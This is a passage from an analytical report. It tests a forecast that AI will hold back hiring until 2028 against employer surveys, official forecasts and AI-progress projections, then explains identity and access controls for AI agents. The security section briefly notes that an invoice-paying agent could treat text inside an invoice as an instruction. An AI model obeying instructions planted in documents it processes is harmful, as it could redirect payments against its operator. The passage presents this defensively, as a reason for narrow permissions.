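The last column approaches 200. At that level, half of the people find work during the year and the next 100 take their place:

200 ÷ 2 + 100 = 200

People adjust equally quickly in both cases, but in the second the total never falls. If only a quarter found comparable work each year, the total would approach 400. If the annual group shrank to 50 people and half still found comparable work each year, the total would settle at 100.

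For the number of people without comparable work to drop much by 2028, AI also has to displace people more slowly. Suppose the first group lost their jobs in January 2024 and the last in January 2027. The total would peak at 188, then fall to 94 by January 2028 and 47 by January 2029. Even if AI displaced no one after that last group, a quarter of the peak number would still lack comparable work at the end of 2028, the year in Crosby's forecast.

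Assuming that the number halves every year is also optimistic. Two-thirds of the operators in the government survey had some kind of work after a year, but often at lower pay. Some of the women in the census records had still not caught up after ten years. People who find comparable work tend to do so early, and those still without it later may have outdated skills or have given up.

Hiring could recover even if the number of people waiting stayed at 200. Employers would be giving 100 displaced people comparable work every year, and their recruitment might look quite healthy. Crosby's forecast of job growth could also come true.

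AI has mostly reduced hiring rather than caused layoffs, so the people in each new group are often graduates. New groups can therefore keep appearing even if AI stops improving. If companies permanently hired fewer junior programmers, each graduating class would still include people who had trained for jobs that no longer existed. The groups would shrink only as students chose other subjects.

### How students are responding

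Students have started to choose subjects other than computing. Undergraduate enrolment in American computing programmes fell by more than 12 percent in the year to autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrolment records from colleges. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) puts the two-year fall at 18 percent for undergraduates and 27 percent for graduate students. Undergraduate enrolment across all subjects still rose slightly.

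News about AI and entry-level programming jobs is the obvious explanation and fits the timing. Some of the fall may also be the end of a boom, since computing had been one of the fastest-growing subjects. Graduate programmes also enrol many foreign students, who may have stayed away because of visa rules or costs.

The change among new students could be much larger than 12 percent. If a degree takes four years and each year group is the same size, each group makes up 25 percent of the total. Without any students changing subject partway through, a 12 percent fall would require the new group to be about half the size of the one that had just graduated:

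12 ÷ 25 = 0.48

Some students certainly changed subject, so the actual fall in new entrants was probably smaller. Even so, the total does not show everything that is coming.

This will have little effect on the job market in 2028. Most students who graduate that spring chose their subject in 2024, and those who started in autumn 2026 will normally finish in 2030. Some current students will switch subjects, but the number of new programmers looking for work will fall mostly after the 2028 date in Crosby's forecast.

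If companies want junior programmers again in 2028, they could soon face a shortage, because unusually few will be graduating. Crosby warned in a 2025 interview with CRN that companies leaving junior posts empty would be short of experienced staff in five years, so the two shortages could overlap. Martins (2026), in *Businesses cutting jobs for AI risk undermining future talent*, also reports that companies are using AI to help cut headcount and that this puts future skills at risk. Such cycles can repeat, because students respond to today's job market but graduate four years later. High pay in 2030 could attract too many of them again.

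Fewer graduates will create a shortage only if employers want to hire more than there are. If AI permanently reduces the need for junior programmers, smaller classes may match the smaller number of jobs. Companies can also hire people with other degrees, and AI tools may help those people do the work. I think a shortage of experienced staff is more likely than a shortage of beginners, because no company can give someone five years' experience in a few months.

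A shortage of applicants would at least help people who had missed out earlier, because employers might then consider someone who finished college in 2025 and has worked in another field since. They have little reason to do so when there are plenty of new graduates.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI is spreading much faster than mechanical telephone switching did. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes how inventors had developed the technology by the 1880s, but AT&T began installing it widely only decades later and took most of a century to finish. Each town switched suddenly, but the national rollout was slow enough that some displaced operators moved to exchanges in other cities, whereas a customer service worker can't escape AI by moving.

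Telephone switches also only ever automated operators' work, so young women could still become typists. AI systems keep getting better at many kinds of office work, so someone who loses a support job and retrains as a bookkeeper may face the same problem again. More than half of the young workers in ADP's sample were in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, while operator jobs made up about 2 percent of young women's employment. Exposure doesn't mean a job will disappear, but it leaves fewer obviously safe alternatives.

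Other differences give more reason for hope. Mechanical switching did little for the rest of the economy. It saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year, and AT&T often raised its prices when it installed dials. AI could make many companies more productive, and they might need more staff if they cut prices or offered new services. AI could also help people retrain, for example by giving a former receptionist cheap accounting lessons at their own pace.

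Chinese imports hurt factory workers in particular towns, and many of these workers lacked degrees and didn't move. AI, by contrast, has so far mainly affected people in their early twenties, who have less invested in one occupation and more time to change. Both histories suggest that young people adapt best. But the young women who missed out on switchboard jobs could turn to a growing number of other entry-level jobs, and it is unclear whether today's graduates can.

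Much depends on whether employers invent such jobs. *AI-Driven Replacement Of Workers Will Be 'Fairly Significant'* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Raphael Bostic, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, complained in October 2026 that businesses were showing a "lack of imagination" about the work AI might create. This is a fair worry, but doctors, rather than the telephone company, thought of hiring medical stenographers, and they may have wanted them for years while operators were in such demand.

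## Employer surveys and other forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Most American employers report that AI has changed the size of their workforce very little, and few expect large cuts in the next year. Official and professional forecasts for 2027 and 2028 show an ordinary economy, with neither a slump caused by AI nor a marked upturn in 2028. By contrast, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, puts the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Crosby's forecast does not closely match either the official and professional forecasts or the AI Futures Project's.

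### What employers have done so far

Each August, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) asks firms in New York and northern New Jersey whether they use AI and how it has changed their workforce. In 2026, 61 percent of service firms used it, up from 40 percent in 2025 and 25 percent in 2024, according to the New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). The table shows the workforce changes that service firms using AI, or planning to, had made or expected to make. Its 2025 figures come from the New York Fed's *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025).

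| Because of AI, the firm... | August 2025: past six months | August 2025: expected in next six months | August 2026: past six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laid off workers | 1% | 13% | 4% |
| Hired fewer workers | 12% | Nearly 25% | 15% |
| Hired more workers | 11% | 10–15% | 13% |
| Retrained workers | Just over a third | Nearly half | Just over a third |

Firms that held back hiring outnumbered firms that laid people off by almost four to one in 2026. This supports Crosby's account, in which AI mostly leads firms to leave posts unfilled. But nearly as many firms hired extra people because of AI. The survey counts firms, not workers, so it can't show whether AI raised or lowered employment overall. For example, one bank cancelling 200 trainee posts would outweigh dozens of small firms each adding an AI specialist.

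AI use is less common in the country as a whole. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it at 17 to 20 percent of businesses between December 2025 and May 2026. Many of the businesses that don't use AI are small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper based on the same survey, finds that 18 percent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26. Weighting firms by employment raises the figure to 32 percent. AI had reduced employment at only 2 percent of firms. Two-thirds of the firms using AI used it only to help people with their tasks.

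In the paper, firms that used AI in more parts of the business, or invested more in changing their operations, were more likely to have cut jobs. After accounting for those two factors, the researchers found no significant link between individual workers' AI use and job cuts. The direction of cause is uncertain because a company that is already cutting costs may also adopt AI more widely. If AI is the cause, job losses should grow as companies move from giving workers chatbots to reorganising departments. Among the firms using AI, 57 percent had it in three or fewer business functions, so many could still expand its use.

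### What finance chiefs expect

The Federal Reserve banks of Richmond and Atlanta run a quarterly survey of chief financial officers with Duke University. For a separate study of AI, researchers collected 603 responses from the survey's members in November and December 2025 and surveyed a second group of finance executives, for a total of about 750 responses. The Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026) reports little evidence that AI had reduced employment at these firms or that executives expected it to do so soon.

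The same study produced a more alarming number. Fortune (2026) reports that 44 percent of the CFOs planned some AI-related job cuts. The cuts they had in mind were small, however. Across the economy they would come to about 502,000 jobs in 2026, or 0.4 percent of the total. If the firms planning cuts employ 44 percent of workers, their average cut is:

0.4 ÷ 0.44 = 0.9 percent

A company with 1,000 employees would lose nine posts. Nationally, that would be about 42,000 jobs a month, roughly three times the announced AI cuts that Challenger has counted. It is also not far from the 33,000 a month estimated from ADP payroll data on the assumption that AI caused the whole gap among young workers. The 42,000 and 33,000 figures are both rough, but they come from quite different evidence, and both are small compared with the drop of 800,000 in monthly hires since 2019.

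The CFOs also expected routine clerical jobs to shrink by about 2 percentage points by 2028, HR Dive reports, while technical roles such as engineer and data analyst grew. This would be a gradual change in who works at these companies, with no turning point in 2028. Clerks who lose their jobs may not be able to move into the new technical ones.

Firms in the regular survey are more optimistic about total employment. The Richmond Fed's *CFOs Concerned About Inflation, Cost Pressures* (2026) reports that the 474 to 524 firms that responded in May and June 2026 expected their full-time workforce to grow by an average of 3.6 percent in 2026 and 2.3 percent in 2027. If all American employment grew by 2.3 percent, employers would add about 300,000 jobs a month in 2027, and job growth would return a year before Circana expects the disruption of hiring to end.

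Those expectations look much too high. Payrolls have grown by about 70,000 a month in 2026, an annual rate of roughly 0.5 percent. Even the median firm in the survey expected 1.7 percent, about three times that rate. The firms on the panel may be healthier than average, and the survey excludes companies that have closed.

Of the surveyed firms that were laying off workers or leaving openings unfilled, 57 percent said they did so because they were unsure about demand, a reason that has little to do with AI.

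### Why stated plans are a poor guide to 2028

Service firms in the New York Fed's survey have twice expected many more AI layoffs than they later reported. In August 2024, about 13 percent expected to lay people off because of AI within six months, and a year later 1 percent reported doing so. In August 2025, 13 percent again expected such layoffs, and in August 2026, 4 percent reported them.

This test is imperfect because an August forecast runs to February, while the next August's survey covers the six months after that. Many firms also started using AI between the surveys, so the group answering the question changed. Still, both misses were large and in the same direction.

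Employers are better at predicting whether they will use AI at all. Early in 2025, about 9 percent of American firms planned to use it within six months, and about that share were using it by the end of June, according to a note from the Federal Reserve (2026). Expectations were also close to the outcome in a Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper summarised by TechInformed. In late 2025, just over 20 percent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were. Businesses were less accurate in 2023, when they expected the share to rise by more than a quarter and it rose by 14 percent.

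A manager can buy a software subscription at will, but the number of people a company employs next year also depends on its customers, how many staff resign and whether the software works as well as promised.

Most of these questions also cover only the next six or twelve months. In a St. Louis Fed survey covered by TechInformed's *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?*, 49 percent of those who answered the staffing question expected no noticeable effect from AI in the next 12 months, and nearly 20 percent expected to need slightly fewer staff. One accounting firm said AI had increased the work it could handle by 30 to 40 percent, so it had less need for a planned expansion. Any accountants it doesn't hire as a result are the kind of missing hires Crosby described. But the firm can hardly know how many accountants it will want in 2028, when it may have more clients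 and will have different software.

Many companies have no workforce plan for AI. Mitchell (2026), in *Only 11% of firms have fully planned for AI impact*, reports that the Conference Board, a business research group, surveyed 775 leaders in several countries and found that only 11 percent of companies had fully built AI into their workforce planning. Another 35 percent had done so for some roles, functions or locations, while 34 percent were still discussing it and 13 percent had not begun to assess it.

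These figures also cast doubt on Crosby's date. In November 2026, nearly half of these companies had not included AI in any staffing plan. To get through the disruption by the start of 2028, they would have to make a plan, carry it out and stabilize in about 13 months.

### Official and professional forecasts

Federal Reserve officials publish economic projections four times a year. The table gives the officials' median projections from June 2026, as listed in Yardeni Research's *FOMC SEP Monitor*. It also gives the median forecasts from the Philadelphia Fed's early 2026 survey of professional forecasters, which EconomicGreenfield's *Philadelphia Fed* (2026) reproduces. The officials' figures are for the end of each year, while the forecasters' are annual averages.

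| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, Fed officials | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| Unemployment, professional forecasters | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Economic growth, Fed officials | 2.2% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Economic growth, professional forecasters | 2.5% | 2.1% | 2.1% |

Crosby told CRN in January that unemployment would peak at about 4.7 percent and growth would pick up in 2028. Neither group expected this, and their forecasts hardly change from year to year. Unemployment in November 2026 was 4.0 percent, lower than every figure in the table, so the medians would now imply a slight rise.

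The officials' forecast of 4.2 percent unemployment in 2028 is the same as their long-run estimate. Forecasters who can't foresee a particular shock two years ahead usually assume that the economy will return to normal, and a median hides anyone who expects something unusual. The forecasts therefore don't show that these economists studied AI's effect on jobs and dismissed it. Even if the 4.2 percent forecast proves accurate, hiring may not have recovered.

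The officials' interest rate projections are more useful, because in January Crosby gave lower rates as one reason to expect an upturn in 2028. In June 2026 the Federal Reserve held its main rate at 3.5 to 3.75 percent. The median official expected it to be 3.8 percent at the end of 2026, 3.6 percent at the end of 2027 and 3.4 percent at the end of 2028, according to the St. Louis Fed. The rate at the end of 2028 would then be only about 0.2 points lower than in June 2026, which is unlikely to cause a hiring boom.

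### Gartner and Dario Amodei

Gartner's forecast is the closest to Crosby's. In November 2025 the advisory firm said AI's effect on the number of jobs worldwide would be neutral through 2026, and that by 2028 AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. Gartner's claim is stronger than Crosby's, because job growth could return in 2028 for other reasons even if AI were still destroying more jobs than it created.

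Gartner has forecast such a turning point before, also two or three years ahead. In December 2017 it predicted that AI would become a net creator of jobs in 2020, adding 2.3 million and eliminating 1.8 million. The pandemic obscured any effect AI had on employment that year, so the prediction is hard to assess.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was much more pessimistic. He told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. That period runs until May 2030, so today's low unemployment doesn't prove him wrong.

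Amodei expects far greater job losses from AI than the finance chiefs do. Raising unemployment from 4 to 10 percent would put about 10 million more Americans out of work. At the pace of job cuts that the finance chiefs planned for 2026, that would take 20 years, even if nobody who lost a job ever found another. Amodei must therefore expect AI's effect to accelerate greatly. He has a commercial interest in warning that AI can replace graduates, because the warning advertises AI, although it is an unusual way to promote a product because it also invites regulation.

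### Why the AI Futures Project moved its forecast to 2027

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives the AI Futures Project's new forecast for two milestones. The first is a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the authors think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The second is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. The authors give this a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

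Their main evidence is a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with staff. It combined the results of many tests into one score and found that the score of Anthropic's models had been rising by about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. That is 1.9 times the earlier pace, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. METR guessed that AI's own contribution to the research accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Together, the two numbers give:

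1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

AI was therefore progressing about 1.7 times as fast as in the past. This is important because better AI can speed up AI research, which then produces still better AI sooner.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date of the first milestone in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" (its judgement about which experiments are worth running) gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. Staff members' reports of how much faster AI makes them give mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to simulated futures that match METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027. Several of these methods draw on the same company's experience, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

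METR's estimate is also quite uncertain. Its 95 percent interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old pace, and different assumptions about how hard the tests are gave results anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, AI's contribution would almost vanish:

1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 1.08

The scores have clearly been rising faster, but the forecast depends heavily on how much faster and why. Even in the most aggressive version of the group's model, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4 percent chance. This is a reason to doubt the model and some reason to doubt the measurement.

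On 16 August, a week after Crosby's talk, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expected faster progress than the others, then gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Twelve weeks later, the whole group considered 2027 likely. They were right to respond to new evidence, but a forecast that moved this far in twelve weeks could move again.

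The group has also published a check of its earlier work, and Circana does not appear to have published one of its own. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of how AI might develop. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and raised that estimate to 75 percent in July 2026. At 65 percent, the scenario's transition from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. However, the group concluded from METR's report that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

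### Why this conflicts with a recovery by 2028

Crosby expects businesses to adjust to working with AI and then expand. That requires AI to change slowly enough for them to finish adjusting. Suppose an insurer spends 2027 working out how many junior analysts it needs alongside the AI agents of 2026. If AI that outperforms its best analysts goes on sale that December, the insurer will have to start again, and it may ask whether it needs any analysts at all.

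The earlier calculation about repeated shocks assumed that AI displaced the same number of people each year. Under the AI Futures Project's forecast, that number would probably grow just when Crosby's forecast requires it to shrink. A white-collar company could sell far more in 2028 than in 2026 and still have no reason to hire.

Payrolls could still grow while office hiring collapsed. Automating white-collar work could make many services cheaper, and people might spend the savings on manual work that still requires human workers, such as construction or care for the elderly. That growth would fit the narrowest reading of Crosby's forecast, though few people at XChange would have called it a recovery.

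### Why employment may lag far behind capability

Employers can take years to adopt an AI system that is already able to do a job. The best evidence for this lag is that AI systems have improved enormously since 2023, yet the gap in young workers' employment has widened at a fairly steady pace and total payrolls have kept growing. AT&T's slow rollout of mechanical switching is an older example.

Use of AI inside firms is still thin. At the median service firm using AI in the New York Fed's 2026 survey, only 17 percent of workers used it. Three-quarters of service firms described their investment as minimal to modest, and only about 5 percent called it a major strategic investment. If the median firm is typical, the share of all service workers in the region who use AI at work is about:

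0.61 × 0.17 = 0.10

The one-in-ten figure is rough, because large firms may differ from the median and some people use AI without their employer adopting it. But it suggests most of the adjustment is still to come.

Better AI would remove some obstacles to adoption but not others. Only about a quarter of the firms not using AI said that it was not yet good enough to benefit their business. About half said that it didn't suit their kind of work, and about a third lacked staff with the skills to use it. More than a third worried about privacy, security or confidentiality, and a similar share doubted its accuracy. A law firm that won't let client files leave its offices, for example, would have the same objection to a more capable model.

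METR's score is also based mostly on tasks with a clear goal and a checkable result, which much office work lacks. For example, a manager who asks for a plan to keep an unhappy customer may not know what a good plan looks like until the customer has stayed or left, and will want a person to be responsible for it.

The lag could still be shorter than it was for earlier technologies. AI that outperforms experts at almost everything could teach staff to use it, check its own work and connect itself to a company's old software, which would remove several of the obstacles firms now report. Slow companies could also lose customers to new competitors with very few employees, and would then cut jobs without having adopted AI. Adoption can also be fast. The share of New York service firms using AI rose from 25 to 61 percent in two years.

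A long lag would make a hiring recovery in 2028 more plausible, but not for the reason Crosby gives. If most companies take until the 2030s to reorganise around AI, they won't be "through" the turnover in 2028. Hiring could still recover that year because AI's effect in any single year would be too small to prevent it, but then AI probably wasn't the main thing holding hiring back in 2026 either.

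### The forecasts compared

| Forecaster and date | Claim | Horizon | Basis | Stated uncertainty | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosby, August 2026 | AI disrupts hiring, then job growth could return | Through 2027, then by 2028 | Adviser's judgement, with some link to Circana's sales model | "Could" and "probably", with no numbers | Circana sells data to technology vendors and resellers |
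| Fed officials, June 2026 (Yardeni Research) | Unemployment of 4.3%, then 4.2% | End of 2027 and of 2028 | Each official's own projection | Published with the range of officials' views | None |
| Professional forecasters, early 2026 (EconomicGreenfield) | Unemployment of 4.4% | 2027 and 2028 | Median of a survey | 18–24% chance of a shrinking economy in each of the next few quarters | Some sell forecasts |
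| Finance chiefs, late 2025 (Fortune) | AI-related cuts of 0.4% of jobs | 2026 | Survey of about 750 | Plans differ, with 44% expecting some cuts | Employers may play down cuts |
| Finance chiefs, May–June 2026 (Richmond Fed) | Their own employment grows 2.3% | 2027 | Survey of about 500 firms | Median firm expects 1.5% | Firms may want to sound healthy |
| Gartner, November 2025 | AI creates more jobs than it destroys | By 2028 | The firm's own analysis | No probability | Sells advice on technology |
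| Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go, with unemployment of 10–20% | Between 2026 and 2030 | Expected progress in AI | "Could", with wide ranges | Runs a company that sells AI |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | Several models, most influenced by METR's report | 35–65% | None obvious, but its authors want AI development to slow down |

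The AI Futures Project disagrees with most of the others about what AI will be able to do. The finance chiefs answered questions about AI in late 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR measured, and were presumably thinking of software much like what they already used. Crosby describes an adjustment that ends, which implies a similar view of AI. This disagreement should be the first to resolve, since it will be fairly clear by the end of 2027 whether AI companies still need human researchers.

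Amodei and the finance chiefs could agree about what AI will be able to do and still disagree about how quickly companies will adopt it. He expects companies to replace junior staff soon after AI can do their work, whereas the finance chiefs, who would have to approve the replacement, plan to cut fewer than one job in 200. The finance chiefs know their own companies better than Amodei does, but he probably knows more about what his company will be selling them in 2028. Gartner's forecast also raises the question of whether companies that save labour with AI will use the savings to create other jobs.

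Crosby and the Federal Reserve officials disagree more about the wider economy than about AI, so future inflation and interest rates will do more to settle their disagreement than evidence about AI will.

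## Why AI adoption raises demand for identity and security products

The evidence supports Crosby's forecast for security better than his forecast for jobs. An AI agent needs accounts and permissions to do real work, and companies need a way to manage them. Identity software sales also grew much faster in 2026 than business software sales overall. But AI products are still a small part of identity companies' revenue, older causes explain much of the growth, and American employers are advertising fewer security jobs than they did in 2025.

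### How identity and access management works

The five steps of identity and access management (IAM) are easiest to follow when the user is a person. When a wholesaler hires a bookkeeper, it identifies her by creating an account in her name. Each time she logs in, the software authenticates her by checking that she is the one using the account, usually with a password and a code from her phone. It then authorises her to open the ledger but not the personnel files. It records what she opens and changes. When she leaves, the company revokes her access by closing the account.

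Some frauds involve several systems. Suppose someone changes a supplier's bank details at two in the morning and a large payment goes to that supplier ten minutes later. Each action may look normal in its own system's records, but security information and event management (SIEM) software collects the records from both systems and can alert a person to the combination.

A firewall controls which computers may connect to each other. It could let the wholesaler's accounting server send data to the bank but nowhere else. A gateway controls web traffic in a similar way, so a company can use one to stop staff from uploading files to AI tools it hasn't approved.

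### An AI agent that pays supplier invoices

Now suppose the wholesaler wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The quickest way to set this up would be to give the agent the bookkeeper's password. The agent could then do everything she can do, and the records would show her name on payments she never saw. To stop the agent, the company would have to change her password.

A safer way is to give the agent an account of its own, known as a non-human identity, with only the permissions the job requires. They might look like this:

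| System | The agent may | The agent may not |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice mailbox | Read messages and attachments | Read any other mailbox |
| Purchasing records | Look up orders and deliveries | Create or change an order |
| Supplier list | Look up bank details | Add a supplier or change bank details |
| Bank | Pay listed suppliers up to $5,000 per invoice and $50,000 a day | Pay anyone else or exceed the limits |

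The third row matters most because a single fraudulent email might be enough to redirect a supplier's money if the agent could change bank details as well as send payments.

The agent also needs authority from someone, in this case the finance manager who delegates the task. Its permissions should never exceed those of the person it is working for. If a clerk who may approve only $1,000 asks the agent to pay a $4,000 invoice, the agent should refuse, even though its own limit is $5,000. Otherwise the clerk could use the agent to get around the company's rules.

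Permissions should also be short-lived. Before each batch of invoices, the agent proves its identity with a cryptographic key and receives a token, a digital pass that lists what the agent may do and expires after, say, ten minutes. A thief who stole the token could use it for at most ten minutes, whereas a stolen password could work for months.

For every payment, the system should record the invoice, the matching order, the agent's identity and the person who delegated the task. If the wholesaler discovers in March that it paid an invoice twice in January, it can find both payments and ask the finance manager what went wrong. When that manager leaves, the company has to end the delegation, or the agent will keep spending money on the authority of someone who no longer works there.

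The agent can still make mistakes with these controls in place. It might pay a fake $4,000 invoice that appears to come from a listed supplier, or treat text inside an invoice as an instruction. The permissions only limit the damage, in this case to $50,000 a day, so the wholesaler still needs someone to check a sample of the payments.

### What NIST and other standards bodies have settled

The draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, to tackle these problems. It proposes adapting standards that companies already use for people and ordinary programs.

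Several of those standards would fit the wholesaler's agent. SPIFFE gives a program a cryptographic identity, so the agent can prove which program it is. OAuth, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, sets out how to issue and check the tokens. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth and can confirm which person the agent is working for. SCIM automates the creation and removal of accounts across many systems, which would help the wholesaler close all the agent's accounts at once. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI systems to outside tools, already uses OAuth for permissions.

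Much of the technology therefore exists, and a company with modern identity software may be able to manage a simple agent without buying much more. The harder problems require judgement. Booth and colleagues ask how to give an agent the fewest permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. This is easy for an agent that pays invoices, because the task is narrow. But an agent told to "prepare for the audit" might need almost any file in the company. Making it ask for each one would save little time, while a mistake could expose anything if it had access to them all.

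NIST has not finished this work. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's draft drew more than 600 formal responses and that in November the agency was still planning a project to demonstrate the methods. Unfinished standards could delay some purchases, since a cautious company may not want a product it will have to replace. They also create work for advisers. In *Okta Sees ‘Breakout Quarter’ With Partners Amid Agentic Identity Push* (Alspach, 2026), Todd McKinnon, chief executive of the identity company Okta, told CRN that partners have a big opportunity "because customers are confused".

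Many companies still lack basic security measures for AI. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) presents a study of 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches. Fewer than half were actively securing non-human identities, and only 40 percent used access controls on their AI models and data. About one in five had suffered an attack on an AI model or application, and 92 percent of those organisations lacked proper access controls for AI.

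The 92 percent figure sounds damning, but 60 percent of the whole sample lacked such controls, so most victims would have lacked them even if the controls made no difference. A fairer comparison is how often each group suffered an AI-related breach. If the two questions meant the same thing by access controls, the rates were:

Without controls: 0.20 × 0.92 ÷ 0.60 = 31 percent

With controls: 0.20 × 0.08 ÷ 0.40 = 4 percent

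The difference is still very large, though some of it probably reflects better overall security at the companies with controls. IBM also sells products of this kind. All the organisations had suffered a breach of some kind, so the rates don't apply to companies in general. But the result fits the invoice example, in which narrow permissions prevent some attacks and limit the damage from others.

### Confidential data in AI tools

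Employees paste confidential material into chatbots, which creates a separate demand for security products. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), a press release for the telecoms company's annual breach report, says the share of employees who frequently use AI tools rose from 15 to 45 percent in a year. It describes this as growth in "shadow AI", the use of AI tools that an employer hasn't approved.

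The report itself is less alarming on this point. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes it as counting regular users of AI on work devices "authorized or not". An employee who uses the company's own Copilot licence every day is presumably part of the 45 percent. A better measure of the risk is that 67 percent of users reached AI services through accounts that didn't belong to their employer. If regular users are typical in this respect, the share of all employees who regularly use AI through such accounts is:

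0.45 × 0.67 = 0.30

The type of account matters because an employer can monitor and close its own accounts and negotiate what the AI company does with the data, but can't do any of this with an employee's personal account, which the employee keeps after leaving. Staff most often submitted source code.

Breached organisations also report more of these incidents. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, a law firm's summary, says that incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20 percent in 2025 to 43 percent in 2026. They cost $5.39 million on average, 8 percent more than the $4.99 million average for all breaches in the study. Part of the rise in incidents may come from companies looking harder for them, since few could spot them when chatbots were new.

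AI assistants can also expose confidential files inside a company. Suppose a manager accidentally shared a salary spreadsheet with the entire staff years ago. The mistake did little harm while nobody knew where the file was. An assistant that searches every file an employee can open could find it as soon as someone asks what the sales team earns. The IAM software would have worked as designed, because the employee had permission to open the file.

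A related problem arises when individually harmless files reveal something sensitive together. For example, travel bookings to one city, a lawyer's calendar and a new folder name could show that a company is about to buy a competitor. Checking permissions on each file separately won't catch this. Booth and colleagues ask how a company could decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several files.

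One remedy for overshared files is data classification software, which scans documents and labels them as, for example, public, internal or confidential. Other products can then stop staff from pasting a confidential document into an outside chatbot, or stop an assistant from using it in an answer. McLarty told Alspach that interest in classification was "directly tied to AI".

However, clients who say they are worried about leaks may not yet be spending much to prevent them. Computer Weekly's *Security market shifts to MSP, identity and infrastructure* reports that sales of data security products fell 33 percent in the first few weeks of 2026, according to Context, a firm that tracks sales through technology distributors and resellers. Context attributed the drop to customers pausing after buying encryption and other products to comply with European rules. A few weeks of mainly European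 data isn't enough to judge demand in the United States, and some companies may already have classification tools as part of a larger software subscription.

### What Crosby's growth figures measure

Besides the 21 percent rise in IAM sales, Crosby reported growth of 12 percent for SIEM and 10 percent for network gateways and firewalls. Although Alspach mentions a "survey", all three figures almost certainly come from Circana's sales records. Circana's channel awards announcement (2025) lists IAM, SIEM, and gateway and firewall software among the company's sales categories. Circana counts network security hardware separately, so the 10 percent may leave out physical firewalls.

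Crosby's growth figures most likely compare the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025, because Circana had published its results for those months just before the talk. They could also cover a single quarter or a full year. If they do cover the first half, IAM sales grew more than two and a half times as fast as sales of all software and services, which grew 8 percent according to Circana. SIEM sales grew 4 percentage points faster than the total, and firewall sales only 2 points faster.

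Circana expected growth in software and services to slow to 4 percent in the second half of 2026, and listed cybersecurity among the investments that would support that growth. The release contains no separate forecast for security, so Crosby's claim could hold even as overall growth slows, provided that security products keep growing faster than the rest.

Only identity stands out in Crosby's figures, since growth of 10 or 12 percent is ordinary for security. Perini and Soltysik (2026), at IDC, expected worldwide security spending to rise 11.8 percent in 2026 and security software spending to rise 14 percent.

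Crosby gave no dollar amount for IAM, which makes its importance hard to judge. If it made up 5 percent of software and services sales a year earlier, its contribution to their 8 percent growth was about one percentage point:

0.05 × 21 = 1.05

If it made up 15 percent, it contributed more than 3 points. A reseller deciding whether to hire an identity specialist would want to know which is closer.

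Companies usually pay for employee identity software by the user. American payrolls have grown at an annual rate of only about 0.5 percent in 2026, so hiring can't explain a 21 percent rise. Companies must be buying more features for each employee, paying higher prices, covering staff who previously had no such software, or managing more non-human identities.

Identity companies may also be selling more through resellers and less directly to customers, which would raise Circana's figure without any extra demand. Okta's recurring revenue from deals involving partners rose 130 percent in the quarter to 31 October, while its total revenue rose 12 percent. Okta's partners include consultants who don't report sales to Circana, and the quarter came after Crosby's talk, so this can't correct his figure. But a small change would be enough. Suppose the identity market grew 12 percent and resellers'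 share of it rose from 40 to 43 percent:

1.12 × 43 ÷ 40 = 1.20

Resellers would then report growth of 20 percent, almost the same as Crosby's figure.

### What identity companies earn from AI

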